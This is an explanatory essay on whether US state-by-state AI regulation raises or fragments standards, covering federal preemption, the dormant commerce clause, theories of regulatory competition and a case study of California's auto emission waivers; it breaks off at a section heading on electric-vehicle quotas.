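# Does state-by-state AI regulation raise standards or fragment them?

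## Who may regulate AI in the United States

Congress can pass AI laws that bind the whole United States, and each state can pass its own. So far the states have passed most of the laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and many other states have narrower laws. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it. Many of the remaining laws regulated very little, such as those in sixteen states that set up bodies to study AI.

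Congress has passed no statute that overrides state AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The question returns to Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. The leading bill is being revised to protect stronger state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

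Supporters of state regulation hope that strict states will lead others to raise their standards. Critics expect a patchwork of state rules that differ enough on the same subject to require separate compliance work. *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), a law review article that favors a large state role, concedes that the patchwork "may or may not be desirable". The outcome depends partly on constitutional law, which determines what a state may require of an AI company and how much of that power Congress can take away.

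### State power and federal supremacy

States do not need federal permission to regulate AI. They have a general power, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power, so it must rely on a specific grant in the Constitution. For AI, the obvious one is its power to regulate commerce among the states.

When valid federal and state laws collide, the federal law wins. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and the displacement of state law that follows is called preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, sort the Supreme Court's cases into these kinds:

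- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into the statute, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services".
- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal goal. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado there.
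- **Field preemption:** federal regulation fills a subject so completely that states have no room left, which is why a state cannot write its own radiation safety rules for nuclear plants.

Field preemption is the most drastic form of preemption because it removes even state rules that agree with the federal ones. But courts define the fields narrowly. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until a state agency found adequate storage for spent fuel, because the state's reason was economic and not radiation safety.

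In every case judges look for what Congress intended. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace a state's police power, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has done so inconsistently. There is little federal text on AI for judges to interpret. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) doubts that many of the disputed state laws can be challenged as preempted until significant new federal regulation exists.

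### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

If Congress legislates, it can decide how much freedom states keep to regulate AI. It can set a floor, which is a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a federal rule that they may not exceed. It can also impose a moratorium, which bans state rules for a set period without putting a federal rule in their place.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, and one state wanted the report within 72 hours.

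| What Congress has done | What the state may do | When a company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Require 72 hours | Within 72 hours, in that state |
| Set 15 days as a floor | Require 72 hours | Within 72 hours in that state, 15 days elsewhere |
| Set 15 days as a ceiling | Nothing stricter than 15 days | Within 15 days everywhere |
| Passed a moratorium, with no 15-day rule | Nothing until the ban ends | Never, while the ban lasts |

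The state's plan fails in both of the last two rows, but the outcome for the public differs because somebody still receives a report under the ceiling.

Real statutes are more complicated than the table. Some ceilings forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under that wording, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both the state and federal rules. But under the same wording, a state may still be able to copy the federal duty and add its own remedy. Our state could then keep the 15-day deadline and let people harmed by a late report sue for damages.

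When federal law sets a floor, it can be hard to tell whether a state law is stricter. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that sets the shorter deadline and covers fewer kinds of incident is harder to rank. Some consumer finance statutes deal with this by naming a federal agency to judge whether a state law conflicts with the federal one, and by forbidding the agency to find a conflict where the state law protects consumers better.

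Congress might also set a 15-day deadline without addressing state laws. A company could meet both that deadline and a state's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. A court could still find that Congress had chosen 15 days as a deliberate balance, which would prevent states from requiring faster reports. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the plaintiffs claimed under state law that a car without a driver's-side airbag was negligently designed. The federal car safety statute preserved liability under state common law, but the Court blocked the claim because federal regulators had wanted manufacturers to choose among several kinds of restraint. Eleven years later, the Court allowed a similar claim about seatbelts because it found that giving manufacturers a choice was not an important federal aim in that case. A legislature that wants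 to allow stricter state rules should say so in the law.

A federal moratorium that only bans state AI laws could be challenged as unconstitutional, because Congress may not simply order states to stop legislating. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring Congress to also create a federal scheme that regulates the private companies involved. It is less clear how much federal regulation would be enough, since the 1978 airline statute barred state rules while also cutting back federal ones.

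### Why the President cannot do it alone

An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials. It is not a statute, and it places no duty on a state legislature. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the order President Trump signed against state AI laws in December 2025 therefore left all of them in force. An order can send government lawyers to court or put a state's federal grants at risk, and a state may back down under that pressure, but it remains legally free to refuse.

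A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency that authority, expressly or by implication. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. The underlying principle, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is that a federal preference for another policy does not displace state law.

David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws through its authority over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that states regulate such commerce all the time, in an exchange that The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) recounts. The two claims are compatible because Congress has the power Sacks described, but until Congress uses it, states may act within a limit that courts enforce.

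### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

That limit is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that some state laws are invalid even where Congress has not legislated. The doctrine is aimed mainly at protectionist laws, which favor a state's own businesses over those from other states.

Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, even if it does not openly favor local businesses. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them at its plant 31 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know the fruit came from there. The company would have had to build a $200,000 plant it did not otherwise need. The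 Court struck down the order. Under its test, an even-handed law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is upheld unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Court also noted that this was not a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not in effect control business beyond its borders. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt such a rule, since virtually every state law has some effect outside the state, and it upheld the dismissal of the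 case.

California's win was narrow enough that a challenge to an AI law with heavy, well-documented costs is still possible. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health interests, but the other six did not reject that kind of weighing. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Barrett agreed with them about the burden but voted for California because she thought the costs and benefits could not be compared. So five of the nine justices accepted that costs falling mostly out of state could count as a substantial burden.

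Bullock expects the state frontier laws to survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. The laws do not favor local companies, and their purpose is safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that such laws are unlikely to deliver much safety for what they cost, but courts usually leave that judgment to legislatures. Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* offers a better argument against them. A farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but an AI company cannot afford to train one frontier model for California and another for everyone else. A state rule on training therefore changes the product for the whole country.

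Frazier's point is strong against a law that dictates how a company trains its models, but much weaker against one that requires the company to publish a safety document or report an incident, because the company can do both without building a second model. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that technology companies can now often tailor their services to each state's law, and that courts have begun to recognize this.

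### Building models and using them

Frazier's argument depends on a distinction, central to the whole dispute, between rules on development (building an AI system) and rules on deployment (using the system or offering it to the public). For example, a requirement to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons applies to the developer, while a requirement to tell job applicants that software is screening them applies to the employer, as the deployer.

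The case for federal control is strongest for AI development. Training a large model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so companies sell much the same model nationwide. Federal agencies also have expertise in weapons and national security that states would struggle to match. States have a stronger case for regulating deployment, because they already regulate housing, insurance and schools and know their local markets. Frazier draws roughly this boundary, as do Fu and Phillips-Robins, but they disagree about urgency. Frazier thinks only the federal government may regulate frontier development, even while Congress has not legislated. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing in September 2025, before the three frontier laws, found that the threat of conflicting state development rules was plausible but had not materialized.

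Federal drafters have also distinguished between developing AI and deploying or using it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on AI development. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would bar states from imposing certain new duties on developers but keep state rules for deployers and users.

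Developing AI and deploying it are hard to separate in practice. A company that trains a model and offers it through its own chatbot is both developer and deployer. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records may have become a developer without meaning to. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, required both developers and deployers to prevent discrimination in jobs, housing and other important decisions. A federal ban on state regulation of AI development alone would have blocked the act's duties for developers but not for deployers. Broadband Breakfast raises the concern that if courts read "developer" broadly, the clauses meant to protect state privacy and civil rights law may fail.

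### What "safety" means

People debating whether state laws make AI safer often conflate four things that can change independently. The first is the legal duty, such as a 72-hour deadline for filing reports. The second is enforcement, meaning whether an office has the staff and the will to penalize late reports, or whether injured people can sue. The third is what companies actually do, and the fourth is how much harm occurs.

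A stricter legal duty does not always change what companies do. Bullock describes California's frontier law as requiring safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If so, the law changed little in practice, though it may make it harder for developers to stop writing and publishing them. One government can also enforce a duty that another created. When Congress took over food labeling rules, it let states enforce the federal standards but not change them.

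Harm is the hardest of the four to measure. Catastrophes may be so rare that years without one prove little about any law, and a rise in reported incidents may only mean that companies have started reporting them. Statutes and enforcement records are easier to compare across states, but they are evidence of duties and penalties, not of a fall in harm.

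## Four predictions about state regulation and how to test them

Scholars have made four main predictions about what happens when states regulate the same industry separately. States may undercut each other with weaker rules, strict states may lead others to raise their standards, states may learn from each other's experiments, or their rules may diverge. Much of the theory comes from environmental law, where states have long competed for factories. Each prediction holds only under certain conditions, and AI regulation meets some of them better than others.

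### Race to the bottom

In a hypothetical example, the residents of two neighboring states, A and B, would prefer strict pollution rules. Each state can keep its rules strict or relax them to attract factories. The table ranks the outcomes for each state's residents from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), counting both jobs and clean air.

| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
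| **A relaxes** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by relaxing whatever B does. If B stays strict, A draws factories away from B, and if B relaxes, A keeps its own factories. B faces the same choice, so both states relax, no factory moves, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The race-to-the-bottom prediction requires that companies can move, or at least that officials believe they might, and that states cannot make a binding agreement. It also requires that residents want the strict rule despite the jobs the state would actually lose. A state whose residents care more about jobs than clean air is not racing to the bottom when it adopts a lax rule.

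*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) adds three conditions from the political scientist Kathryn Harrison. A state is more likely to give in to a company's threat to leave if the threat is credible, the departure would hurt the state, and weakening the rule would lose politicians little support. A company that depends on a local port or workforce may threaten to leave without meaning it.

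Law professors long treated the race to the bottom as a main reason for federal environmental law. Richard Revesz taught this view before he attacked it in a 1992 article. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates his objection. States that compete for companies are selling the right to locate there. Competition among sellers is good for most markets, so anyone who thinks it is bad for this one needs to explain why.

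Revesz relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state chooses a tax on business capital and an environmental standard. More capital raises wages, but to attract it the state has to give up some tax revenue and clean air. Competition pushes the tax down until it just covers the public services that businesses use, such as police and fire protection. Each state then tightens its standard until a little more clean air would cost residents more in lost wages than it is worth to them. In the model, that outcome is best for the country as well as the state.

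*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2013) lists the model's strong assumptions: there are many states, capital moves freely and its owners are fully informed, pollution stays inside state borders, and governments do what is best for their residents. Revesz accepts that real states do not meet these assumptions, but he argues that the resulting mistakes can go either way. A company with enough market power can extract a rule that is too lax, while a state with enough market power can impose one that is too strict. Similarly, a state that collects more in taxes from a factory than it spends on serving it will accept too much pollution to attract the factory, while a state that subsidizes factories will regulate them too strictly. A federal floor corrects only the rules that are too lax. Revesz adds that if Congress took over environmental standards, states could still compete by cutting taxes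 or weakening other protections.

Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, replied with a survey of people who set or influence state standards. Nearly a third of the regulators said their state had altered a standard when another state had a less stringent one, and a substantial minority of states relaxed standards to attract industry. Yet studies of where companies build had found that environmental rules played only a small part in the decision. Engel concluded that states were giving up clean air for no economic gain. If she is right, a race to relax standards can do damage even if no company moves, because officials act on the fear that one will.

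Revesz answered that the standards may have been too strict before the states relaxed them, and that even a small effect on location could make relaxing them worthwhile. He is right that the survey cannot rule this out, but his model is not evidence that it happened. Millimet concludes that theory alone cannot settle the debate.

Revesz accepts another argument for federal rules, which people often confuse with the race to the bottom. A state whose pollution blows downwind keeps the jobs while people in other states suffer the harm, so it will allow too much pollution even if no company threatens to leave. This argument may fit frontier AI better than the race to the bottom does, because if someone used a model to help build a biological weapon, most of the victims could live outside the state that collects the developer's taxes.

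### The California effect

David Vogel described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it after the state whose car emission standards others followed. A strict state can raise standards elsewhere in two ways. Companies may apply its rule to everything they sell, which protects people in states without such a law, or other legislatures may copy the rule. A company that follows a rule voluntarily can stop when it becomes inconvenient, while a copied law binds the company until the legislature repeals it.

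Company-wide compliance can also lead other states to copy the strict rule. A company that has already paid to meet the rule has a reason to support the same law in its home market, where the law would burden competitors that sell only locally.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford studies the Brussels effect, which is the European Union's similar influence on companies around the world. Her conditions for it apply to states as well:

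- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its government has the expertise and staff to write and enforce detailed rules.
- The government chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply treat that market differently from the others.

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving helps explain when to expect a California effect and when to expect a race to the bottom. A rule on factories gives a company a reason to build its factory elsewhere. A rule on products sold in California applies wherever the company has its offices, so the company can't avoid it by relocating to Texas. AI laws can take either form. A law that covers every chatbot offered to Californians is hard to escape, but a law that covered only models trained in California would encourage companies to train them elsewhere.

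### When a company sells one version everywhere

To illustrate Bradford's last condition with invented numbers, suppose a company sells 10 million units nationwide. Meeting a strict rule costs $100 a unit, and developing and maintaining a separate version for the strict states costs $600 million.

If the company sells the strict version everywhere, it pays 10 million × $100, or $1,000 million. If it makes two versions, it pays the $600 million plus $100 for each unit it sells in the strict states:

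- With 12% of sales in strict states, two versions cost $600 million + $120 million = $720 million. The company makes two versions.
- With 45% of sales in strict states, two versions cost $600 million + $450 million = $1,050 million. The company sells the strict version everywhere.

The tipping point is the share of sales, *s*, at which both options cost the same. In millions of dollars, 600 + 1,000*s* = 1,000, so *s* is 40%. For any company the formula is

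*s* = 1 − *F* / (*c* × *N*)

where *F* is the cost of a separate version, *c* is the extra cost per unit and *N* is the number of units sold. The more a separate version costs, the smaller the share that strict states need. If it cost $1,000 million or more, even a tiny strict state could change the product nationwide, provided the company kept selling there.

But the company might stop selling in the strict states. It will leave if its profit there, before the cost of the rule, is less than the cost of the cheapest way to comply. If those states make up 12% of its sales, it sells 1.2 million units there and complying costs $720 million, so it leaves if it earns less than $600 a unit. If they make up 45%, it sells 4.5 million units there and complying costs $1,000 million, so it leaves only if it earns less than about $222 a unit.

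Suppose it earns $300 a unit. Its profit in the strict states is then 3,000*s* million dollars, which covers the cost of a separate version once *s* reaches 30%. That gives three outcomes:

| Share of sales in strict states | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Leaves the strict states |
| 30% to 40% | Makes two versions |
| Above 40% | Sells the strict version everywhere |

If a state with 12% of sales acted alone, this company would stop selling there. If states with another 30% of sales copied its law, the company would sell the strict version nationwide. So copying by legislatures can lead a company to comply nationwide, as well as result from it.

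The example leaves out price increases, lost customers and damage to the company's reputation, among other factors. It still shows why Frazier's point about training rules does not extend to a notice that appears only to users in one state, because a company can keep that notice separate at almost no cost.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can then copy what works and avoid what fails. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues apply this idea to AI and expect state experiments to drive much of American policy.

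States only work as laboratories if they try different things, somebody measures the results, and other legislatures check them before acting. Brandeis also assumed that a failed experiment would hurt only the state that tried it, which is doubtful for frontier AI because the effects of a bad training rule or a disaster can cross state borders.

States may also run too few experiments, as Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A politician who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, but if it succeeds, every other state can copy it without taking the risk. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. Mallinson and colleagues add that good ideas spread slowly and incompletely among the states, and that Congress may never adopt even the successful ones.

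When a law does spread, that is not proof that anyone learned anything. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), studied how antismoking rules spread among the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence of four routes:

- **Learning:** a city adopts a rule that has worked elsewhere.
- **Competition:** a city considers what it might gain or lose to its neighbors, for example if smokers can go to restaurants in the next town.
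- **Imitation:** a city copies a larger one, whether or not the rule worked there.
- **Coercion:** a higher level of government pushes the city toward a policy or blocks it.

Larger cities were better at learning and relied less on imitation, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effects of the other routes. The same four routes exist among states, where the federal government can use grants to apply pressure. Only learning gives much reason to think that the copied law works. Timing helps identify learning, because a state that copies an AI law before anyone has enforced it cannot have learned from its results.

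### Patchwork, and why companies ask for a federal rule

The patchwork prediction is that state rules will diverge and stay different. Mallinson and colleagues describe two costs for businesses, which have to find out what each state requires before they start and then pay to comply with each set of rules. Uncertainty can also put off investors. But companies can play states against each other to win favorable terms, so the same differences that raise costs may contribute to a race to the bottom.

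The number of state laws is a poor measure of the cost of complying with them. A company can satisfy ten different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. But if one state requires a chatbot company to keep conversations for a year and another requires it to delete them after a month, the company can't offer the same version of its product in both states.

States can have good reasons to regulate differently. Revesz favors state control as a starting point because people's preferences and the costs and benefits of a rule vary from place to place. *Federalism & Algorithms* makes a similar point about AI, where policies often differ because people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Revesz makes an exception for products that are much cheaper to make on a large scale, because differing standards would break up their national market. He is less concerned about rules on how goods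 are made, since the goods can still be sold anywhere. AI models do not fit neatly into this distinction, because a rule on training affects both how a model is made and the finished product.

Companies that face conflicting state rules may ask for federal regulation themselves. Suppose the strict states in the example above are three states with incompatible rules, which together account for 45% of sales. To stay in all three, the company needs three extra versions at $600 million each, plus $450 million in unit costs, for a total of $2,250 million. A national rule with the same $100 unit cost would cost the company $1,000 million, so it could sincerely support a strict federal law.

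Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian used this kind of reasoning in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) to explain early federal environmental laws, including the first national car emission standards. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman applied it to climate policy in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007). If they are right, strict state laws can raise standards nationwide even if no other state copies them, because such laws give industry a reason to lobby Congress.

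The company in the example would save money if Congress passed a strict national rule, more if it passed a weak one that states could not exceed, and most if it passed a moratorium. But Revesz notes that established companies sometimes want regulation because it keeps new competitors out. So a company's support for "a national standard" does not show whether it wants more protection or less.

### What studies of state competition found

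Researchers have tested for a race to the bottom, mostly in pollution policy, by checking whether states change their policies when their economic rivals do. In a race to the bottom, states should follow laxer rivals and ignore stricter ones. Evidence that states react to each other is not enough, because they would also do so in a race to the top.

Several early studies did not find that pattern. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), whose work Konisky summarizes, measured strictness by what manufacturers in each state spent on controlling pollution. They found that states reacted to their immediate neighbors within two years and to more distant states within five, but only to states that had started out stricter. Levinson (2003) confirmed that states respond to their neighbors. The theory predicts that competition would grow stronger after the Reagan administration gave states more control over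 environmental policy, but he found no convincing evidence that it did.

*Clean Air Federalism* (Potoski 2001) compared state clean air programs with federal requirements and found that a good number of states exceeded them. If the race to the bottom had been strong everywhere, states would have stayed at the federal minimum.

The record on enforcement is less reassuring. Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste law each year from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to rival states, sometimes by enforcing more and sometimes by enforcing less. A post on the politics site Good Authority quotes Konisky suggesting that states that enforced more may be advertising a clean environment to attract service companies, or coordinating their efforts.

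Averages across all states could hide a race among the most vulnerable ones. Konisky checked for this in his conference paper by separating out states with small or slow-growing economies, mobile businesses or heavily polluting industries. He found modest evidence that states with small economies responded more to their rivals. The other characteristics did not help predict a race.

Neal Woods, by contrast, did find signs of a race to the bottom. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was more lax. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) studied laws that forbid a state's own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. It found that economic competition helped these laws spread, both among neighboring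 states and among a wider group of economic rivals.

Konisky and Woods then worked together on *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which analyzed 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement and found the one-sided pattern that the theory predicts. In surface mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This is better evidence than the earlier studies of enforcement because it covers a much longer period and reverses one of their own conclusions about air pollution. A state may therefore keep a strict law but compete for companies by enforcing it weakly.

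States can also compete on several policies at once. *Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) found evidence of this in data from 1977 to 1994. This finding supports Revesz's warning that a federal rule on one subject may shift the competition to another.

These studies are limited evidence about AI regulation. They cover fields in which federal law already set minimum standards, so they cannot show how far states would lower theirs without a federal minimum. They also do not establish what residents wanted, so we cannot tell whether a fall in standards was a race to the bottom or a sensible correction.

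### What each prediction would look like in practice

The four predictions differ on the strictness of state rules, their spread across the country, their direction over time and companies' behavior.

| Prediction | Level of rules | Spread | Direction over time | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Below what residents want | Economic rivals weaken their rules in turn | Down; states follow laxer rivals and ignore stricter ones | Companies move, or win concessions by threatening to |
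| California effect | Close to that of the strict state | Other states copy the strict rule, or companies apply it without a law | Up | Companies use the strict version everywhere, or support similar laws elsewhere |
| Laboratories | Varied at first, then close to what worked | States copy successes after results come in | Up or down, depending on the results | Practices differ during the trials, then converge |
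| Patchwork | Varied, with no common level | Many states act, but their rules remain incompatible | No common direction | Companies make separate versions, leave some states or ask for a federal rule |

A race to the bottom in AI regulation would be easy to miss. Most states have few AI rules to weaken, so researchers would have to look at bills that failed, were vetoed or lost their main provisions after companies threatened to leave. A list of enacted laws would not show these outcomes.

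Company conduct can also make a state law seem more influential than it is. A developer that follows California's rule nationwide may be continuing what it did before, as with the safety protocols that Bullock describes, or responding to customers or European regulators. Researchers can credit California only if they know what the company did before the law took effect and what changed when it did.

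A ratchet requires standards to rise repeatedly and not come back down, so a burst of new laws in a single year cannot show that one exists. Testing for one takes several years of evidence, preferably including a recession or a change of government, to see whether states keep strict rules when doing so becomes harder.

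## Auto emissions: one strict state with federal permission

Car pollution is the oldest American test of whether one strict state can raise standards for the rest. Since 1967 federal law has barred every state except California from setting emission standards for new cars, and since 1977 it has let the others choose between California's standards and the federal ones. Under that arrangement, limits on smog-forming exhaust tightened for almost four decades. It has worked much less well for greenhouse gases, and in 2025 Congress revoked part of California's permission to set its own standards.

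### How Congress settled on two standards

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out how smog forms over Los Angeles and identified cars as a key source. California's first tailpipe limits, for model year 1966, allowed 4.3 grams of hydrocarbons and 44 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half of what an uncontrolled car emitted. These figures come from the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), an independent review that Congress requested.

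Carmakers opposed California's limits. After losing, they argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers began to ask for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own rules. James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators that if he made cars, separate laws in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would be the last thing he would hope to see. In 1965, Congress gave the federal government power to set emission standards.

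The 1965 law left state standards in place, but two years later Congress displaced them for every state except California. California's delegation won the exception by pointing to the state's smog and its head start in regulating emissions. The statute doesn't mention California by name, but it offers a waiver to any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. A Senate committee reasoned that manufacturers could handle a single variation at modest cost, and Senator George Murphy expected California to act as a "testing agent" for the country.

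By 1977 many states were struggling to meet federal deadlines for clean air and wanted the cleaner Californian cars. Congress responded with section 177 of the Clean Air Act, which lets them adopt California's standards but not write their own. A House committee thought this would add little to manufacturers' costs, because they had to build cars for California anyway. Since then a strict standard has spread in these steps:

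1. The California Air Resources Board adopts a standard. It must find that the state's standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones.
2. The board asks the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. EPA must grant it unless the board's finding is arbitrary, California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or manufacturers lack the technology or the time to comply at a reasonable cost.
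3. Another state may adopt the standard if its version is identical to California's and it acts at least two years before the model year begins. It does not need EPA's approval, but it cannot enforce the standard until California has its waiver.
4. The copying state may not force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the Californian car and the federal one. Congress added this condition in 1990.

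The words "taken together" in the first step date from 1977. Before then, each California standard had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart. The change let the board accept more of one pollutant to cut another. From 1981 to 1993, California allowed 7 grams of carbon monoxide a mile when the federal limit was 3.4, but for most of that time its limit on nitrogen oxides was stricter than the federal one.

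In 1996 a federal appeals court described the compromise, saying that manufacturers had wanted one standard and feared 51, but got two, the federal standard and California's. By 2006 EPA had granted most of California's requests to enforce its own rules, but often slowly. In August 1990 the California Air Resources Board asked for permission to require computers in 1994 models that warn drivers when emission controls fail, and EPA did not agree until October 1996.

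### Who moved first

The table gives the first model year for each standard.

| Standard | California | Federal | Federal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of fumes from the engine's crankcase | 1963 | 1968 | 5 years |
| First hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits | 1966 | 1968 | 2 years |
| First limits on evaporating fuel | 1970 | 1971 | 1 year |
| Nitrogen oxides at 2.0 grams a mile | 1974 | 1977 | 3 years |
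| Hydrocarbons at 0.41 grams a mile | 1977 | 1980 | 3 years |
| Nitrogen oxides cut by a further 43% | 1989 | 1994 | 5 years |
| Low-emission program | 1994 | 1999 in the Northeast, 2001 elsewhere | 5 to 7 years |
| Second low-emission program; federal Tier 2 | 2004 | 2004 | None, but a slower phase-in |
| Greenhouse gases | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years |
| Electric-vehicle quotas | 1998, then postponed | Never | |

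Most of these dates come from the National Research Council, which adapted its comparison from material that California's own regulator prepared. They show who acted first, but not that the federal government acted because California had. EPA, rather than California, usually set the first standards for diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines.

Congress also once set stricter targets for car emissions than California had. The 1970 Clean Air Act called for cuts of 90% from the 1970 federal limits by model years 1975 and 1976, to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide a mile. Federal limits did not reach those levels until 1980 and 1981. California reached the hydrocarbon level earlier, in 1977, but did not beat the federal government to the carbon monoxide level.

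In 1990 the California board defined four categories of cleaner car and began letting each manufacturer sell any mix that met an average for its whole fleet. The permitted average for organic gases, which help to form smog, fell every year, from 0.250 grams a mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003, a cut of 75%. Manufacturers said the technology would not be ready in time, and the board expected them to need electrically heated catalysts. They found a cheaper solution in more heat-resistant materials, which let them place the catalyst closer to the engine, where it warmed up faster.

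Other states used section 177 for the first time. Massachusetts, New York and Maine adopted California's program between 1991 and 1993, and the rest of the Northeast had pledged to follow. EPA could not respond with a stricter national rule because Congress had barred one before model year 2004. In the fall of 1993 the carmakers offered to sell cleaner cars than federal law required in the 49 states outside California if the northeastern states gave up the program, and above all its electric-vehicle quotas.

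The negotiations took more than four years. The cleaner cars reached the Northeast in 1999 and the rest of the country in 2001, three years before EPA could have required them. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused the deal and kept California's rules. EPA still calculated that the Northeast would get larger emissions cuts from the deal than if the whole region had copied California, largely because cars arriving from other states would be cleaner too.

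This episode is the best evidence that when some states copied California's program, companies changed what they sold in the other states too. The National Research Council concluded that manufacturers would have had no reason to bargain if the technology had not been developed for California or if other states had lacked the right to adopt its program.

Once EPA was free to tighten its own standards, it borrowed from California. Its Tier 2 standards set fleet averages, let manufacturers choose among emission categories, and required low-sulfur gasoline. They gave heavier passenger trucks until 2009 to comply fully, two years longer than California did. Some experts told the Council that the two sets of standards were by then practically equivalent, while others thought the difference still mattered.

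Greenhouse gases were an exception to the pattern. In 2002 California's legislature ordered the board to limit them, and it set standards starting with 2009 models. EPA refused the waiver in December 2007, although at least fifteen states had said they would copy the standards. In 2009, after a change of president, EPA granted the waiver. It then issued national standards starting with 2012 models, and California agreed that cars meeting the national standards would count as meeting its own.

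The leading interpretation of this history is Carlson's *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2008). In what she calls iterative federalism, federal law gives one state or group of states special power to regulate but also holds them to national standards, and each level of government then builds on the other's latest rule. She counts at least nine rounds of car standards. Carlson reverses Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's account, in which state laws prompt federal ones. She argues that decades of federally authorized rulemaking gave California the expertise to regulate greenhouse gases, and she thinks the state would not have regulated them otherwise.

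The two accounts explain different periods. Industry's fear of New York and Pennsylvania explains the laws of the 1960s, and its fear of electric-vehicle quotas explains the offer of 1993. Carlson better explains the years between, when California kept producing new standards under a federal waiver. Her estimate of the usual federal delay, a year or two, is too low, since several steps took three to five years or longer. Her model also works only if the federal government is willing to take its turn.

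### The electric-vehicle quotas

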